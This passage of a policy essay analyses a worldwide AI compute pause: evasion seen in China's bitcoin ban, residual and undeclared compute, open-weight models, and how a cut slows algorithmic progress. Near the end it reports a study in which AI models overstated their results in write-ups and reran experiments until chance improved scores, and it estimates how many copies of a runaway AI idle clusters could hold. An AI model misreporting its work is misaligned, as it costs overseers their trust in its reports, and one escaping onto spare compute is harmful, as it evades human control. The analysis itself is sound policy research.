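Some of the missing capacity moved abroad. Between April and August 2021, the US share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent. Rauchs attributes part of a 20 percent rebound in July and August to Chinese machines restarting overseas. The exact amount is unknown because American companies were also buying new machines. By December, the world's hashrate had almost fully recovered.

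Less reassuringly for anyone planning a pause, the Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped, because they could hardly have built 30 EH/s of secret capacity in a single month. The researchers' map relies on the internet addresses that miners show to mining pools, the groups through which they share rewards, and Chinese miners had probably disguised theirs until they felt safer. The pools that supplied the data covered only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, so the true amount of mining in China is uncertain, but the reported zero was almost certainly false.

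The ban also weakened over time. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* put China's share of bitcoin mining at 14 percent in October 2025, or 15 to 20 percent by another estimate. Miners were using cheap electricity that remote provinces could not send elsewhere, and some local governments had built more data centers than they could fill. Making and selling mining machines had remained legal. Canaan, a leading manufacturer, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, China had nearly as much mining speed as the entire world had in June 2021, though newer machines need much less power to reach the same speed.

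Under a worldwide AI pause, owners would have fewer places to move their chips, and a large training cluster is harder to hide than a shed of mining machines, which can work separately over a slow connection. A few servers running a finished AI model are much more like the shed. Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total speed from public data, yet observers still disagree about single events. When a Chinese industry figure claimed in December 2025 that a crackdown in Xinjiang had removed about 100 EH/s, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) estimated the loss at about 20 EH/s. No comparable public data exists for AI chips, so if owners quietly switched some back on, no worldwide total would reveal it.

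## What would keep running during a pause

On the extrapolated stock of 50 million H100e, a 90 percent cut would leave 5 million running, and governments would control less than half of that. Suppose the register covers 95 percent of the world's compute, and the owners of 1 percent of registered compute refuse to switch off. The residual compute then divides roughly as follows:

| What keeps running | H100e | Who decides what it does |
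|---|---|---|
| Data centers with permission | 2 million | Governments |
| Registered chips whose owners refuse or stall | 0.5 million | Their owners |
| Clusters below the threshold and undeclared compute | 2.5 million | Their owners |
| Gaming cards, which the 5 million excludes | about 10 million | Households |

Governments could therefore assign about 4 percent of today's compute to the uses they consider most important. Under a 99 percent cut with 99.5 percent coverage, they could assign at most 250,000 H100e.

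### Why open-weight models would stay in use

People who use a closed model send their questions to data centers that the developer owns or rents, so the service stops when those data centers lose power. An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has copied them can run the model without an internet connection, and nobody has a list of the copies.

The most capable open model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the model's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Governments could order the site to remove the weights, which would keep many new users from getting them but would not stop people who already have them. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put total downloads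 of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion. Many of those were probably repeat downloads of small models, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies.

A developer's best chance to make an open model safer is before its release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training. Someone with the weights and suitable data could still try to train hacking skills back in.

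Open models now do work that people pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro did less well in Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions, ranking first among open models but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

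How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open model Ergo 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months on long tasks. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026.

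That lag gives defenders some protection, because they can use a closed model that is better than anything an attacker can download. If a pause shut down the closed models and left the open ones running, defenders would lose that advantage.

### The hardware an open model needs

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. The memory it needs depends on how many bits each parameter takes up, and people can compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. The table also includes a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first and last rows are calculated from model sizes and chip memory.

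| Model | Memory for its parameters | Hardware that can run it | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro at 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes | Three servers with eight Nvidia B300s each | about 60 |
| K3 or K3.1 Pro at about 4 bits | 1.4 to 1.6 terabytes | One server with eight B300s | about 20 |
| K3 at about 2.5 bits | about 0.9 terabytes | One server with eight H200s | about 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B at 4 bits | about 14 gigabytes | One gaming card | under 0.5 |

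The third row matters most for a register. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a compressed version of K3, which has as many parameters as K3.1 Pro. It runs on eight H200s with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which is below both the 16 H100e threshold in MIRI's draft treaty and the 1,280-gigabyte limit that MIRI later added. Compression this strong usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

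One server can handle only a limited number of people at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a K3 service with many users, according to Northflank, a cloud company.

Small models are catching up too. When Qwen 3.8 27B came out in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that on a broad index of AI ability it scored within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a gaming card match the leading models within a year or less. Buterin's pause would leave gaming cards alone, so home users would lose about a year of progress at most.

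### How much service a tenth of the chips could supply

Epoch AI estimated how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, an earlier open model with about 1 trillion parameters. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 made up roughly 40 percent of the world's compute, or 8 million H100e. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Output would fall to 6 billion tokens per second with 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000, as in a long agent session.

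The 5 million H100e left after a 90 percent cut equal five-eighths of those chips. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token and K2.6 uses 32 billion, so K3.1 Pro needs roughly 3.25 times as much work. With the earlier figure of 55 percent for how much of the time such chips are busy, this gives for K3.1 Pro:

tokens written per second = Blackwell estimate × 5/8 × 0.55 ÷ 3.25

Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026, including the text their models read. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, which would bring it to roughly 30 billion by December. Each row of the table assumes that all this demand comes from requests of one length.

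| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | All 5 million H100e, with K2.6 | All 5 million, with K3.1 Pro | The 2 million that governments assign, with K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 206% of demand | 63% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 179% | 55% | 22% |
| 128,000 | 74% | 23% | 9% |

By this estimate, a tenth of today's chips could answer most ordinary questions with a mid-sized model but could not run today's agents on the best open model. The last two columns probably overstate the shortage, since small models handle many of today's requests. But all three columns leave out image generators, recommendation systems and everything else that runs on AI chips.

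OpenAI's figures also suggest that chatbots would be fairly easy to keep running. About half of its 1.74 million H100e served around a billion users at the end of 2025. At the same rate, 2 million H100e would serve about 2.3 billion users.

Agents use far more tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million written tokens per employee per day. At that rate, the 2 million H100e could supply K3.1 Pro to about 22 million people, fewer than the world's 30 million or so software engineers. Usage is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

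### Who would get the remaining compute

If governments left the remaining compute to the market, it would go to whoever could pay the market price. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a million written tokens cost about $12 with K2.6, including the text the model reads, and about $60 with Claude Opus 4.7. A Meta-style user, who generates about a million tokens a day, would cost $12 a day with K2.6. If scarcity raised prices tenfold, a software company might pay $120 a day for an engineer's use, but few students or small clinics could.

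AI companies already ration in other ways. Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it had run short of compute (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

Governments would first have to decide whether to keep running the systems that choose ads and posts. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and outside estimates that You cites suggest that about half of its compute went to recommendations earlier that year. Keeping all of this one company's recommendation systems running would use more than half of the 2 million H100e.

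Hospitals have the strongest claim to keep using AI during a pause, because an interruption could immediately harm patients. They probably need little computing power. Programs that analyze scans are small by today's standards, and a hospital could run a good language model for its paperwork on one server.

Security patching should come next, because attackers would still have their open models. When a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack users before they install the update. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could build attacks this way for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per working attack. At October's H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, $1,000 buys 365 chip-hours. If the attack's price reflects the cost of hardware, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could produce about one working attack a day. Defenders would need enough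 compute to find flaws and prepare updates faster than that.

There is a case for assigning some compute to safety research, because a pause is meant to give people time for it. With 200,000 H100e, a tenth of what governments could assign, safety researchers would have almost half as much compute as OpenAI used on average for all its research and training in 2025. But researchers can also learn from safety experiments how to make models more capable, so governments would probably want to supervise the experiments.

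### Getting better without large training runs

Some of the largest recent gains came from further training of finished models, which takes much less compute than training them from scratch. In January 2025, DeepSeek described an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it trained its V3 model further on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult high school mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. This training took about eight days on 512 chips, less than 4 percent of the chip-hours used in V3's original training. A register that started at 700 H100e would not include a cluster of that size.

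Even less compute can help a smaller model. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere made a model called s1 by fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion parameters, that is, training it briefly on new examples. The training used 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model and took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on the same contest rose from 27 to 50 percent. When the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, the score reached 57 percent, a gain of only two correct answers out of 30.

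These two examples come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and both started from models that had taken far more compute to train. K3.1 Pro is evidence of broader gains. Moonshot made it from K3 in about three months through further training in hundreds of fields, without training a new base model. On the company's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61 percent, up from 56 percent for K3. In Agent Arena, its advantage over the average model was 5.1 percentage points, up from 0.9 for K3. Moonshot hasn't said how much compute the further training took, only that it was substantially more than for K3's own post-training, so the owner of a small cluster might not be able to repeat it.

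Models can also improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. Since OpenAI released the first models trained to do this in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. The extra 8 points equal the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Part of this faster gain comes from the extra training reasoning models receive, so longer reasoning alone would add less.

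Engineers can improve a model's results without training it by giving it better prompts, a search engine, a way to test its code, or a program that divides a job among several agents. *Inference Inflection*, a summary of industry news, reports that such changes raised a score on an earlier Terminal-Bench test from 69.7 to 77 percent, which would mean about a quarter fewer failures. The summary doesn't describe the test conditions, so this is only a rough indication.

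A shortage of chips would limit all these methods. If a model writes ten times as much before it answers, the same chips can answer only a tenth as many questions. Practice on checkable problems also requires many attempts, which would compete with hospitals and other users for the same hardware.

More efficient software would ease the shortage. One technique uses a small helper model to guess the next several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. In a test on recent Nvidia chips, it raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second per user. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even a ninefold drop would nearly make up for a tenfold cut within a year.

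Costs would probably fall more slowly during a pause, because part of the decline comes from training new small models. But a pause might not stop that training. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 5,000 H100e could do in 11 days at the effective speed used earlier. MIRI's treaty would ban such a run, but Buterin's cut would stop it only if the owner's chips were among those that went idle.

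### Is continued use a flaw or the purpose?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI designed their treaty to preserve access to current AI. They think the greatest danger comes from systems not yet built, so switching off today's chatbots would take away a lot that people value and add little safety. A halt that might last decades also needs public support, which would be easier to keep if people could still use the AI they already have. This position depends on MIRI's accompanying ban on research, because otherwise people could keep improving the models in use.

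Buterin, by contrast, would leave some compute running to spare home computers and small countries, not to keep AI services available. If the pause is meant to give people time to prepare, they could use the remaining compute for patching and safety research. But if it is meant to defeat a runaway AI, the AI might operate on any cluster left running. At 20 H100e per copy, 5 million H100e could hold 250,000 copies of a model the size of K3.1 Pro, and a 99 percent cut would leave room for 25,000.

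The same 99 percent cut would end most of the use that MIRI wants to protect. Running K3.1 Pro, the 250,000 H100e that governments could then assign would meet about 3 percent of current demand, even if every request were short. If all of them ran chatbots, and each H100e served as many users as OpenAI's did in 2025, they could serve fewer than 300 million users, and no compute would be left for hospitals, software patching or safety research.

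## How much a one-to-two-year cut would slow frontier AI

The compute left running would also determine how fast developers could build better models. Frontier models, the most capable ones, improve as developers use more compute and researchers find better algorithms, which here include any improvement in method or data that gets the same capability from less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling both the number of chips and the efficiency of the algorithms therefore gives a developer as much effective compute as quadrupling the number of chips alone.

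*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It multiplies the yearly growth in compute per dollar (1.5-fold), hardware spending (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold), then rounds the product down from 11.25.

A 90 percent cut in compute would take effect immediately, but developers would still have the algorithms they already know. The slowdown in AI progress therefore depends mainly on how heavily the search for new algorithms relies on compute.

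### Two extremes and a middle case

Suppose that research doesn't need compute at all, and that algorithms go on improving sixfold a year, a recent central estimate. Developers then make good a tenfold cut in:

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

At that point, developers could use a tenth of the chips to train a model as good as the best one from before the cut, and then start to surpass it. The frontier would therefore not advance during a one-year pause, but it would before the end of a two-year pause.

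At the other extreme, research slows in proportion to the cut in experiments. With a tenth of the experiments, developers make a tenth of the progress, so the yearly gain shrinks from sixfold to about 1.2-fold and they need 13 years to make up for the cut. The frontier would hardly move during a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar assumption. In its model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so that length would stop increasing if compute stopped growing.

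A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, falls between the two:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff and a tenth of the compute, research runs at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent of its former speed.

| How research depends on compute | Speed after a 90% cut | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to make good a 90% cut | Time to make good a 99% cut |
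|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| By Greenblatt's formula | 35% | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 20 years |
| In proportion | 10% | 1.2-fold | 13 years | over 250 years |

The dependence on compute affects the result more than any other factor, changing the time needed to make up for a 90 percent cut by a factor of ten. By comparison, the middle case takes 5.9 years if algorithms normally improve threefold a year and 2.2 years if they improve twentyfold.

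Developers could also shift chips from serving customers to research. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. If it kept a tenth of its chips and used them all for research, its research compute would fall by a factor of 6.4 instead of 10, and the middle case would take 2.4 years.

The table assumes that every frontier developer loses the same share of its chips. A company with an exemption might not slow down at all. The table also assumes that the sixfold rate would have continued with the same staff and chips, but companies achieved that rate while rapidly adding both. Researchers with fixed resources would probably make slower progress even without a cut, so all the times in the table may be too short.

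### How fast algorithms have improved

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences between them show what compute alone contributes. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average. At the frontier, better algorithms added 0.297 units a year, so the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability was:

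e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

By these figures, algorithms accounted for a little over half of the progress, and a tenfold cut in training compute sets progress back by 0.39 units, or about eight months at the normal rate.

The estimate is very uncertain because each Llama family has only four models. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold. Researchers had more chips every year, so none of these figures measures what would have happened with fewer.

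*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the progress in algorithms depended on growth in training compute, because some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger models. The paper estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, became about 2.1 times as efficient each year, and that improvements that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Two of them, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, produced most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. Without the improvements that depend on scale, efficiency would have risen only about 9 percent a year. If progress at a fixed scale were that slow, a pause would nearly stop it. But the study leaves out later stages of training, which have brought much of the recent progress.

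Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed.

A 90 percent cut would still allow training runs of that size. OpenAI had an average of about 450,000 H100e for research and training in 2025. At the two effective speeds used earlier, a tenth of that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in four to nine weeks. The company would mostly lose the experiments it uses to decide what to train. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the middle case better than the case in which research needs no compute.

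Data from OpenAI suggest that progress has recently sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes 13 of these models, starting with GPT-3.5. On the logarithmic scale it uses, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company trains larger models, so this doesn't show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the loss curve might come from how OpenAI measured loss.

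Progress made with little change in pretraining loss may matter more for a pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Stopping only large pretraining runs would have prevented little of this progress. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to do more reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to look for better methods. A cut in total compute would at least reduce the chips available for both.

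### Whether people can replace missing chips

Companies that lost most of their chips would still have their researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees can presumably replace each other.

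The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. Above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. At 0, it needs both in fixed proportions, and extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw compute. But when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, they estimated −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0.

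The two results imply pauses of very different lengths. If compute has the same weight as in Greenblatt's formula, an elasticity of 2.58 means that a tenfold cut in compute slows research to about 51 percent of its former speed, and developers take two and a half years to make up for the cut. With an elasticity of 0, research slows in proportion to the cut, to a tenth of its former speed, and developers take 13 years to make up for it.

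The data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the result for large experiments badly wrong.

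Even that result doesn't guarantee a standstill. The calculation divides research compute by training compute to get the number of large experiments. If a pause cut both by a factor of ten, researchers could run as many tests as before for models a tenth the size. They would lack tests only for the full-size models they hoped to train after the pause. How much a pause slows progress therefore depends heavily on whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones.

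*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind open frontier models. About half of the methods could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a compute cut to stop research, because no threshold discussed so far would require registering such a small cluster. However, this count gives minor adjustments and breakthroughs equal weight. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several methods on small models and found that some gave the same benefit as using up to 3.5 times as much compute, but that the most valuable methods depended on scale.

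These studies suggest that research is unlikely to slow in proportion to the cut in chips, because small experiments have produced many useful methods. It is also unlikely to continue at full speed, since the largest gains have depended heavily on scale. The middle case, which uses an exponent of 0.45, is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured that exponent in an actual shortage.

### When AI does the research

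AI agents that do research also run on chips, so a compute cut would reduce their number. If they did all the research, a tenfold cut would leave a tenth as many agents with a tenth as much compute for experiments. Greenblatt's formula would then give a tenth of the speed, which turns the middle case into the proportional one. Human researchers would reduce the slowdown, because shutting down chips doesn't affect how many of them there are. If humans and AI agents each did half of the work, research would run at 26 percent of its former speed, and developers would need about five years to make up for the cut.

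Many people worry that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) compares the benefit of extra researchers with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This ratio, r, must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the evidence on whether compute would limit this acceleration is mixed, according to the paper. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion.

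A cut in compute would slow such an explosion even if it could not prevent one. If the speed of research is proportional to the number of chips at every stage, a tenfold cut would turn a one-year acceleration into a ten-year one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, data, and compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. A pause would tighten all three compute bottlenecks at once.

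This is a strong argument for a cut, but it holds only if the chips go idle. A single exempt company could keep running its AI researchers and most of its experiments. Capable AI researchers might also need fewer experiments than people do, which would bring the result closer to Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI researchers on a fixed stock of compute but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't estimate how much either shortage would slow them.

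*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two AI models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, or about 16 days on an eight-GPU server. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated what they had done.

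Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, still did not match it. The agents therefore seem to have lacked research skill more than compute. This was a single task, and newer models may do better. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

AI can speed up research considerably without doing all of it. According to AP (2026), the evaluation organization METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if one counts the extra chips Anthropic gave its researchers.

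Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If research compute grew as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that this growth alone would make research 1.9 times as fast, nearly all of the doubling. New ideas also get harder to find, which would offset some of that gain. Tadepalli concludes that this favors limits on research compute. But the calculation can't confirm how much research depends on chips, because the formula already assumes it.

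### When the chips come back on

A pause can stop frontier AI from advancing for two years but delay later models by less than that. New methods and chips may accumulate during the pause, and developers can combine them in their first large training runs after it ends.

The lasting delay is the progress the world missed, divided by normal yearly progress. The next table applies this to a two-year, 90 percent cut. It assumes effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, 2.5-fold from chips times sixfold from algorithms. It also assumes running compute stays at a tenth of the first day's total until the pause ends, when normal growth resumes.

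| How research depends on compute | Lasting delay if factories continue | Lasting delay if factories stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | none | 8 months |
| By Greenblatt's formula | 10 months | 18 months |
| In proportion | 14 months | 22 months |

In the top left cell, developers end the pause with all the chips and methods they would have had without it, and need only time to use them. In the bottom right cell, the pause delays nearly all progress by almost as long as the pause lasts. A one-year pause halves every figure. Deepening the cut from 90 to 99 percent would add only about four months to the delay in the middle case with factories running. Stopping chip production would add eight, so it matters more for a lasting delay than the deeper cut.

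The delay also depends on how close a dangerous model was to completion when the pause began. In the middle case with factories running, a model that was one month away would be delayed until the pause ended, almost two years later than otherwise. A model that was 14 months or more away would be only 10 months late. Even if research needed no compute, a model on the verge of completion would be at least 1.3 years late, because developers would first have to make up for the cut in compute. A short pause is therefore most useful against a danger that is already near. This supports Buterin's wish to hold a pause in reserve, provided that governments recognize the danger in time.

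Ending a pause could itself be dangerous. If chip factories kept running during the pause, the compute in use would then jump 62-fold, from a tenth of the pre-pause total to more than six times that total. In the middle case, the first large training runs could use about 22 times as much effective compute as the best pre-pause models. More than a year of normal progress would arrive in one generation of models, leaving safety researchers little chance to study intermediate systems. Lifland calls the unused methods behind such a jump a "software overhang".

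OpenAI may recently have gone through something similar on a small scale. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the sudden fall in pretraining loss to OpenAI solving, in early 2026, a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company could then apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of compute at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, part of the sevenfold acceleration is a rebound and will fade. The comparison with a pause is rough, since OpenAI's researchers had plenty of chips for experiments throughout.

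Governments could reduce a rebound by slowing chip production during the pause or by releasing idle chips in stages. If they brought the chips back over a year, each new generation of models would be a smaller advance over the last. Neither measure would affect the methods researchers had accumulated during the pause, which is why Barnett and Lifland want to limit research as well.

### What a year of emergency work is worth

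Supporters of a pause can reply that gaining time is the aim. A delay of 10 months might be enough if people used the two years well, especially if Buterin is right that one year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent effort.

In past emergencies, production has sped up more than discovery. American factories made around 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 700,000 in 1944, a roughly hundredfold increase, mostly by scaling up chemistry that already existed. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in about 11 months, while the previous fastest vaccine took four years and others often took ten or more. That was about 4 to 11 times faster, and it drew on decades of earlier research into messenger RNA and coronaviruses.

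Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer for research into AI safety, if it applies there. Suppose the number of safety researchers rises tenfold. In Larsen and Dean's example, research that doesn't make AI more capable gets 4 percent of the company's compute. If the company kept a tenth of its chips and gave them all to safety research, that research would have 2.5 times as much compute as before. The speed of the work would then be:

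10^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 ≈ 5.4 times the present speed

Two such years would produce about as much safety research as 11 years at today's pace. That is a large gain, but far short of the hundredfold gain Buterin describes. Reaching a hundredfold with the same compute would take about 2,000 times as many researchers, and far too few people have the skills.

Buterin's figure is more plausible for defenses that people already know how to build but have neglected, such as air filters against pandemics or security fixes for old software. If complacent governments would have done almost nothing, one year of real effort could easily achieve more than a hundred years of theirs. The figure is much less plausible for making advanced AI reliably do what people intend, because researchers don't yet know what to build.

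Governments could pay for more emergency safety research today, without a pause. But most of the people who could quickly join that research now work on making AI more capable. A cut in compute would make their current work less productive without forbidding it, so many of them might spend the two years finding methods to use when the chips were turned back on.
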